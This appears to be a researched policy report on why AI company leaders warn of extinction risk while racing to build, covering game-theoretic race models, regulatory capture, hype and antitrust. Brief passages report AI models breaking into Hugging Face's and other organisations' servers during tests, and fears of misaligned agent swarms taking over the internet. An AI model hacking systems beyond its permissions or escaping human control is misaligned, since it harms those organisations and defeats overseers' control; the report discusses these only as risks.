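# Why AI leaders warn of catastrophe and keep building: the explanations and the evidence

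## The warnings, the conduct and four explanations

The heads of several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time, have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and have kept building it. The best known are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

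Most of the warnings concern two kinds of disaster. People might use AI to make a biological weapon or cripple a country's infrastructure, or humans might lose control of an AI system, perhaps after AI has begun to improve AI faster than its makers can follow. The second fear usually concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It also concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system act as its makers intend. When a company issues these warnings while spending heavily to speed up the technology, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", in the words of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

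### The warnings

Fear of an AI catastrophe predates the AI companies. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, gave a similar warning within the decade, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, traces Amodei's concern to October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and joined a long strategy discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei spoke on a podcast about organisations racing one another and neglecting safety. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021.

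Warnings of this kind reached the general public in 2023. In March, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on more powerful systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 professors of AI. The statement contained no probability, mechanism or proposal for a law, so it committed the three executives to nothing in particular. Within days, newspapers were suggesting that the motive was public relations or a wish to shape regulation.

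Some leaders have since estimated the probability of catastrophe, known in the field as "p(doom)". Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Hinton has said 10% to 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects these figures. Altman and Hassabis have said only that their figure is above zero. The estimates are hard to compare because Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction and few of the speakers fix a date. Axios adds that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas a passenger told that an aircraft had a 10% chance of crashing would refuse to board.

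The warnings grew sharper in 2026. In January Amodei published a 38-page essay saying that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three outside organisations. Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

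Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model, and he left before any of his equity vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon argued that the safety work at both companies could not withstand the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake, and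 that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

The reply made the episode unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Speaking for himself, Marks said the companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

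Four days after Coxon's post, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face incident had left him worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of badly aligned AI agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. He said that "pacing" did not mean halting. Altman agreed the same day, and Musk and Hassabis backed the direction. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with an outline for legislation, and Altman and his co-founder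 Greg Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws.

### What the companies went on doing

The companies kept training larger models and raising money. In the week of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own offering at more than $1 trillion. In February Anthropic had dropped a unilateral commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties its safety measures to the abilities of its models. Neither company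 stopped, but both suspended some work while they investigated the summer's break-ins, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

### Four explanations

The most charitable explanation is **sincere belief with coordination failure**. On this account, the leaders believe their warnings but keep building because stopping alone would leave the race to others. Alexander defends the claim that they are sincere. He argues that AI experts with no tie to the companies are just as worried, that the leaders said the same things before they had companies, and that a plot to frighten the public would be stupid. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who first suggested the one-sentence statement of 2023, told Canadian parliamentarians that the idea of a "corporate PR stunt" is "demonstrably false". In his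 testimony, on openparliament.ca, he described executives who think they are a few years from building something that scares them. He said they want someone to step in and defuse the race, but mostly do not believe that anyone can.

Amodei's account fits this explanation only in part. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A race would account for "infeasible", but he considers a pause undesirable because of the benefits he expects from AI and his belief that a careful company can build it safely and raise the others' standards. A leader with those views would keep building to some extent even if every rival agreed to stop.

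**Regulatory capture** is the shaping of rules by the firms they govern, so that the rules serve those firms instead of the public. On this explanation, AI leaders warn of catastrophe so that frightened legislators will write strict rules that keep competitors out. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. He called audits and risk assessments "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A large laboratory spreads them over one family of models and enormous sales, while a business that runs many small custom models would pay them repeatedly. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates reply that small models carry risks of their own, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

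Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had already told the companies in September to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability to government approval. Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Critics who dislike Sacks's politics also accuse the companies of seeking rules that serve their own interests. Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that each of Amodei's September proposals benefits Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of everyone.

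The **hype explanation** is that companies make the warnings, or keep them up, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that companies hoping to be among the most valuable in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), adds that the extinction story draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), says the warnings are aimed at the press and potential investors.

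Serazio says that the warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not". If the executives intend that effect, hype is their motive. Otherwise, hype is a consequence of the warnings and doesn't by itself explain why anyone gave them. It could still explain why the warnings persist, because a company has less reason to drop alarming statements if they attract money than if they drive customers away.

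The fourth explanation comes from psychology. **Moral licensing** is a proposed tendency to feel freer to act badly after doing or saying something good. An executive who has warned the public about the danger may believe they have done their duty and feel less guilty about continuing the work. A related idea is the replacement excuse, the reasoning that an act does no harm because someone else would do it anyway. Coxon had this excuse in mind when he asked researchers still in the laboratories whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". An outsider cannot tell whether someone says this because it is true of the competition or because it is comforting.

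Some critics offer a motive that none of the four explanations covers. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guesses that the builders have something like a religious faith that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it, and that they see themselves as its prophets. Krueger also says some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution, a motive he lists alongside the race and the desire for money. People with such beliefs would be sincere about the danger, and a treaty that ended the race would not remove their reason to build.

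### Whether the leader is sincere and whether the warning is true

Whether a warning is sincere is a separate question from whether it is true, because a sincere person can be wrong and a salesman can exaggerate a danger that turns out to be real. Much of the quarrel of September 2026 confused the two questions. Hubinger's post is good evidence of what Hubinger thinks, but on extinction it gives only one expert's personal estimate of something that has never happened.

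In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, published two days after Coxon's post, Karpf (2026) accepted that the alarmed researchers mean what they say but denied that this is a reason to believe them. In his view, they come from a closed community that has talked itself into extreme conclusions. "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying," he writes of Amodei, though he will not say the same of Altman or Musk. He also doesn't think sincerity qualifies anyone to decide. On this view, the leaders' honesty matters less than who has the power to stop them. Karpf points out that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", and he argues that the outside evaluators Amodei proposes would have little authority without a government behind them and would be tempted by the salaries of the people they were checking.

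In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, divides Coxon's testimony in the same way. He accepts that Coxon can say what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think, having worked with them, but rejects his forecast for the human species.

The four explanations concern the leaders' motives and beliefs. Even conclusive proof that the leaders are sincere would be evidence about the size of the danger only to the extent that they know things others do not. They may, because they work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them.

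### What counts as evidence

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not they believe it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when one driver tells another that the road ahead is closed, but it is less reliable when the speaker gains from being believed. Signing the May 2023 statement was close to cheap talk for a chief executive, who could have signed it out of belief, to influence lawmakers or for publicity, without changing anything they did afterwards.

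A costly signal is an act that someone who did not hold the belief would find too expensive to copy. Expense alone is not enough. Suppose that delaying a model costs a company an amount *c* in lost sales and earns it goodwill worth *r*. An executive who does not believe in the danger delays only if *r* is greater than *c*. An executive who does believe in it also values the reduction in risk, at some amount *v*, and so delays whenever *r* + *v* is greater than *c*. The delay therefore separates the two only when the cost lies in between:

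*r* < *c* < *r* + *v*

If the goodwill is worth more than the delay costs, both executives delay, and an observer can't tell the believer from the cynic. If the cost exceeds *r* + *v*, neither delays, and the observer still can't tell them apart.

In practice, outsiders can seldom see *r*. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that a warning is more credible when it runs against the speaker's financial interest, but that listeners struggle to tell what a company's interest is. For example, one observer may think the extinction warnings frighten off customers and invite regulation, while another may think they are excellent advertising.

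A simple piece of arithmetic helps to keep such judgements honest. Evidence separates two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures by how much: it is the probability of seeing the evidence if explanation A is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if B is true. Multiplying the odds one held beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards:

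odds after = odds before × P(evidence given A) ÷ P(evidence given B)

All the numbers in this example are invented. A reader at first considers two explanations for a chief executive's warning equally likely: (A) the executive believes it, or (B) the executive does not believe it and warns for publicity.

- The executive gives a public warning. The reader thinks 90% of believers in that position would do so, and 75% of publicists. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, and the probability of belief creeps from 50% to about 55%.
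- A letter then turns up, written to a friend years before the company existed, with the same warning in it. The reader expects such a letter from 40% of believers and 5% of publicists, a ratio of 8. The odds become 1.2 × 8 = 9.6 to 1, or about 91%.
- Had a thorough search found no letter, the ratio would have been 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, and the probability would have fallen to about 43%. Plenty of believers write no letters, so the absence of one tells against belief much less than its presence tells for it.

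The multiplication works only when the second piece of evidence adds information beyond the first. Ten interviews in which the executive repeats one prepared sentence should count as closer to one interview than to ten. The ratio also depends on how the letter came to light. If the company's publicists had chosen it from the archive, the 5% would have to rise, and the ratio would shrink.

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while a similar resignation from Anthropic by Mrinank Sharma in February drew about one million. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes much of the difference to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres in between. He also cites the "availability cascade", the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing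 it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is very weak evidence of whether the claim is true (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations lead to different predictions about what leaders said before they had anything to sell, what they say when they expect it to stay private, what they give up, and which laws they support or resist.

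| Explanation | Early statements | Private statements | Costly acts | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief with coordination failure | Warnings begin before the company, and before the speaker has money at stake | As grave as the public ones, or graver | Some real sacrifices, but no lone halt that hands rivals the lead | Support for rules that bind every developer, even when they hurt |
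| Regulatory capture | Warnings begin when regulation is in prospect and the company has a lead to protect | Talk of competitors and the cost of compliance more than of disaster | Few, mostly steps the company wants the law to force on rivals | Support for rules that weigh most on smaller firms; resistance to liability and to rules that bite on leaders |
| Hype explanation | Warnings begin when there is a product to sell or money to raise | Calmer than the public ones, with attention to how the message sells | Brief, visible gestures that cost few sales | Alarm in public, resistance to any binding limit |
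| Moral licensing | No prediction about when the worry began | Real unease, eased by having spoken out | Fewer sacrifices after a warning than the same person would have made without one | Support in words, with little effort behind it |

Some of these cells overlap, and where they do, the evidence will do little to distinguish the explanations. A sincere leader and one seeking regulatory capture would both ask for regulation, so knowing that Amodei wants a law barely helps to tell which he is. The content of the law is better evidence, and so is the company's conduct when a bill that would bind it is close to passing.

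The explanation in the first row also has a weakness. It fits both a company that slows down and one that does not, since either can cite the race, so neither choice is evidence for it. It would be contradicted if a leader resisted a workable rule that held every competitor back equally, because such a rule would remove the obstacle that supposedly keeps the leader from stopping. Sacks's challenge to slow down and ask for nothing in return is a weaker test than it sounds, because it leaves that obstacle in place. A cynic would refuse the challenge, but so might someone who believed the warnings and feared rivals.

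### Why more than one can be true

The four explanations answer different parts of the question. Hype and capture are reasons to warn, the race is a reason to build, and licensing describes how a person might live with doing both. One executive could fear the technology, fear competitors more, notice that the warnings appeal to investors, prefer laws that the company can easily obey, and feel better about building the technology after warning about it.

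Several people in the debate accept that sincere alarm and self-promotion can coexist. Coxon insisted that the insiders' belief "is not a marketing stunt", and Serazio replied that the warning can be both alarm and advertising. Krueger is certain that the concern is real but allows that executives may sometimes exaggerate it to promote a product. The mixture can also differ from person to person. Karpf trusts Amodei's word but doubts Altman's, and Coxon found different states of mind at the two companies he had worked for.

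An executive's reasons for warning can also change over time. A 2013 letter expressing the worry would refute the claim that the executive invented it to sell a product. But the same executive might still repeat it in 2026, weeks before a sale of shares, partly because it attracts buyers.

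## Game theory: when a sincere person would keep building

A common objection to AI leaders is that anyone who really feared the technology would stop building it. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows when that is true and when a person with sincere fears would keep building.

### Two firms and two games

Suppose that two firms can each slow down or race (the numbers are invented). If both slow down, each earns 10. If only one races, it takes customers from the other, so that the racer earns 15 and its rival 2. If both race, neither gains ground and each earns 10 again. Racing also makes a disaster more likely, and the leaders of both firms count that as a loss, *H*, for each firm that races. If *H* is 3, the payoffs are as follows, with firm A's first:

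| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 10, 10 | −1, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, −1 | 4, 4 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (12 instead of 10) or races (4 instead of −1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 4, though both would prefer the 10 they would each get if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies that term to the AI companies' position.

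Now suppose that both leaders think the danger is twice as great, so that *H* is 6:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 10, 10 | −4, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, −4 | −2, −2 |

If A expects B to slow, A now prefers to slow too, because racing alone brings only 9. If A expects B to race, A still races, because −2 is better than −4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. With these numbers, A will slow only if it thinks the chance that B will slow is greater than two-thirds.

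What a warning can achieve depends on which game the leaders are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, an executive who offers to slow down if a rival does changes nothing, because each would gain by breaking the promise. The payoffs have to change, and a fine of more than 5 for racing would be enough, so a sincere leader in this position would want a law that binds everyone. A warning could help bring about such a law, or it could persuade the rival that *H* is 6 rather than 3, which would turn the first table into the second. In the stag hunt, both leaders already want to slow down and lack only confidence in each other, so a believable statement of intent may be enough. But if A puts *H* at 6 and a less worried B puts it at 3, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too.

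Nobody has measured the real payoffs. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma with many players if the payoffs satisfy certain inequalities, and notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races both ways. Dasdan also sets out when repeated play can sustain cooperation. In the first table, a firm that breaks an agreement gains 2 once and then loses 6 in every later round if its rival never trusts it again. Keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as each round matters at least a quarter as much as the one before. Two shops on the same street could easily meet that condition, but it is much harder to meet if the leaders think a single breach could produce a permanent lead, because then there may be no later rounds.

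A leader who thought the danger great enough would stop even if a rival kept racing. If *H* rises to 9, slowing alone gives −7 and racing gives −8. This result depends on each firm adding to the danger. If the first racer makes a disaster as likely as it will ever be, a second adds no risk, and stopping alone is never better, however large *H* is. Much of the disagreement about the leaders is therefore about how much risk one company's participation adds. Anthropic's view is that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one, as a commentary from Fudan University notes.

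### The employees' letter

Anthropic has described its own position as a stag hunt, though without using the term. In June 2026, it said in *When AI Builds Itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). In a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic would prefer to keep building even if the others paused.

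The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) fits the same game. Its signatories wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge requires more than private agreement. In the second table, A's worry can reassure B only if B knows about it, and A must also know that B knows. A public list of names from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta provides some of this common knowledge. Amodei signed, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The number of signatures later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

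The signatories committed to very little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked the government to help prepare mechanisms for pacing AI but did not ask anyone to change pace yet. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. For a chief executive, signing was nearly as easy as signing the 2023 extinction statement, so it adds little evidence of what that executive believes. The letter is better evidence that staff at rival companies see the same obstacle. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

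### The race model

A firm in the tables can only slow or race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how careful to be. Their model works like this:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
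3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, it does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

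The question is where the teams settle, meaning the safety level from which no team can gain by moving alone (a Nash equilibrium). If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the answer is

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety, if the formula gives 1 or more. Take five teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, which gives a safety level of 0.4. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. Winning is worth 0.4 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.002. But it would have won one time in five anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which costs it 0.002. Gain and cost cancel, so the team stays where it is, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

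The same formulas, and those for better-informed teams, give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less hostility always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, because each team has less chance of winning and so less to lose by being careless. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams are careless, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

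Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, ignorance of capabilities is always safest. When every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second-strongest. With full hostility between teams, a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of only 0.2. Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 followed a similar logic. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), the company would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous work if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

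Every team in this model believes in the danger and knows its exact size, yet five of them still accept a 60% chance of disaster. The model therefore strongly supports the sincere explanation as a possibility, but only if the teams are hostile to one another, because teams that did not mind who won would all choose complete safety. A leader may be hostile in this sense without hating a rival, simply by believing that the rival would misuse a working AI. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first implies a high *e* towards China. It is harder to see why *e* would be high between Anthropic and OpenAI, unless each deeply distrusts the other or wants the prize for itself. Wanting the prize is ordinary commercial ambition, which a leader can have while being entirely sincere about the danger.

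The model also leaves things out. No team can withdraw, make an agreement or face a penalty, and the number of teams is fixed.

### Whether to join the race

On grounds of risk alone, a founder is justified in adding a team only if the new company makes a disaster less likely.

Let *R* be the chance of disaster if the founder stays out. If the founder joins, the new company has a chance *q* of building the decisive system, and its greater care lowers the risk of that system to *D*. Its example lowers the risk from everyone else's systems by *B*. But another competitor also makes the whole field move faster, which raises the risk by *A* whoever wins. The chance of disaster with the new company is then

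*R* − *q*(*R* − *D*) − (1 − *q*)*B* + *A*

and joining reduces the risk only if *A* is smaller than *q*(*R* − *D*) + (1 − *q*)*B*. Here are some invented cases in which *R* is 20% and *D* is 12%, with *B* and *A* in percentage points:

| | *q* | *B* | *A* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founder stays out | – | – | – | 20% |
| The company joins and follows | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 18.8% |
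| The company joins and leads | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 19.5% |
| The company leads and adds more speed | 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 21.5% |

Two founders who disagree only about *A* can sincerely reach opposite conclusions. A founder who also counts the benefits of AI, as Amodei does, might join even if the risk rose a little.

Amodei's case for Anthropic rests mainly on *B*. He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", meaning showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His November essay gives recruitment as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He claims that the overall risk could be lower with a company run this way than without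 it.

There is some evidence that *B* is above zero. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that when Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. The Race to the Top predicts this, but Altman had his own reasons to offer reassurance after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers that summer. Also, copying a practice lowers the risk only if the practice works.

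Amodei writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension, and says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling it but that its record supports the strategy. The record cannot settle the matter, because the safety practices that other companies borrowed are easy to count, but nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. There is reason to think that *A* is substantial, since Anthropic, as Karpf points out, is currently winning the race, ahead of OpenAI.

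In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic, by racing to set an example, induces others to race as well as to copy its safety work, and that even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. In the formula's terms, he thinks *D* is not far below *R*. He also discusses Amodei's admission that the Race to the Top works to some extent from behind. If so, a company could keep much of *B* and avoid much of *A* by staying in second place, as in the second row of the table. Amodei answers that the Race to the Top works less powerfully from behind.

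An older complaint is that every founder who worried about safety added another competitor to the race. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control the technology alone. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, later left to start Safe Superintelligence. Each could argue that the race was already under way, and the race model partly supports that argument. With *μ* = 2, full hostility and no information, a third team raises the risk by 33 percentage points, a fourth by 17 and a fifth by only 10, so a late entrant needs a smaller advantage in safety to justify joining. But every later founder can make the same argument. Each decision to join can look reasonable given the earlier ones, even though these three additions together raise the risk in the model from zero to 60%.

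The usual reply is that the talent and money would otherwise have gone to less careful companies. That may be true, and if it is, *A* is small. This reply is also an example of the replacement excuse, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

### Verification, China and antitrust law

If the leaders are in a stag hunt, they need confidence that the others have really slowed down. Training takes place on private computers, so a company could announce a pause while its researchers carried on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* compares what Anthropic wants to arms control, because several laboratories in several countries would have to agree. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluators, whom he calls the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside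 banks. Such inspectors build trust when they confirm that a company is keeping its promises. Ideally they would not reveal how close it is to its rivals, because the race model suggests that this information could make the leading company less careful.

China is the obstacle officials mention most. "We can't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, because China would not. If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is a strong argument against stopping for good, but a weaker one against slowing down while ahead, since a lead gives a team time for precautions. Amodei argues that export controls on chips can preserve the American lead while companies take more care, and that the two governments should also try to cooperate. Governments have ended a commercial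 race by treaty before, when the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Competition with China also does little to explain why American companies race one another, which was Coxon's complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic.

American companies that agree to slow down together face an antitrust problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and a promise to improve products more slowly looks a lot like a promise to produce less. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation even if the fear is unfounded. He considers cooperation ranging from joint safety tests to an agreed pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

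In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting (both are quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

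On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, seeking triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that their lawyers had no leaked documents and built the case from public statements and press reports. The lawyers treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the employees' letter as an early stage of the agreement. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

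The suit shows that the legal risk was real, but not how much cooperation the law prevents. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The request is poor evidence of whether the companies are sincere, because companies that wanted to make AI safer and companies that wanted a comfortable cartel would both like permission to coordinate. Altman's reply is more informative, because it implies that the law had not prevented all cooperation. Antitrust law also can't explain why a company doesn't slow down alone, which the law allows and even these plaintiffs accept.

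### What the models say about the leaders

These models show that continuing to build does not prove a leader disbelieves the warnings, but they do not show that any leader believes them. In the first table, an executive races whether they put the harm at 3 or at zero. Because the choice is the same in both cases, the fact that a company keeps building has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it very weak evidence of what its leader believes.

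A rule that made both firms slow down equally, the test mentioned earlier, would raise the payoff from 4 to 10 for the executive who fears the harm. The executive who sees no harm would get 10 with or without the rule, and would have reason to fight it if their firm expected to win the race.

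## Early statements, private statements and statements made under legal liability

Leaders might keep building whether they are frightened or indifferent, so better evidence of their views has to come from statements they made when they had little reason to exaggerate. Some spoke before they had a company to promote, or sent colleagues messages they didn't expect the public to read. In October 2026, Anthropic also had to describe the dangers of its technology in a document that investors could sue over.

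### Before there was anything to sell

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, was one of the first to warn of the danger. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that careful preparation might avert disaster. As a student, he had little to gain from saying so when few AI researchers took the subject seriously. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. By then he had a start-up to finance, and talk of superintelligence may have helped a little, since one of its first investors, Peter Thiel, also gave money to Yudkowsky's research institute.

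The early record for Hassabis is thinner. According to a 2017 Vanity Fair profile of Musk, Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would be a refuge from rogue AI, and Hassabis answered that the AI would follow people there. Musk later invested in DeepMind. When the founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology, which suggests that they either took the danger seriously or wanted to keep some control.

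Alexander says that the heads of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. He begins with a meeting on 27 October 2013 about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's non-profit. Amodei, then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, took part. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had called the meeting because he, Amodei and a graduate student, Jacob Steinhardt, often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy.

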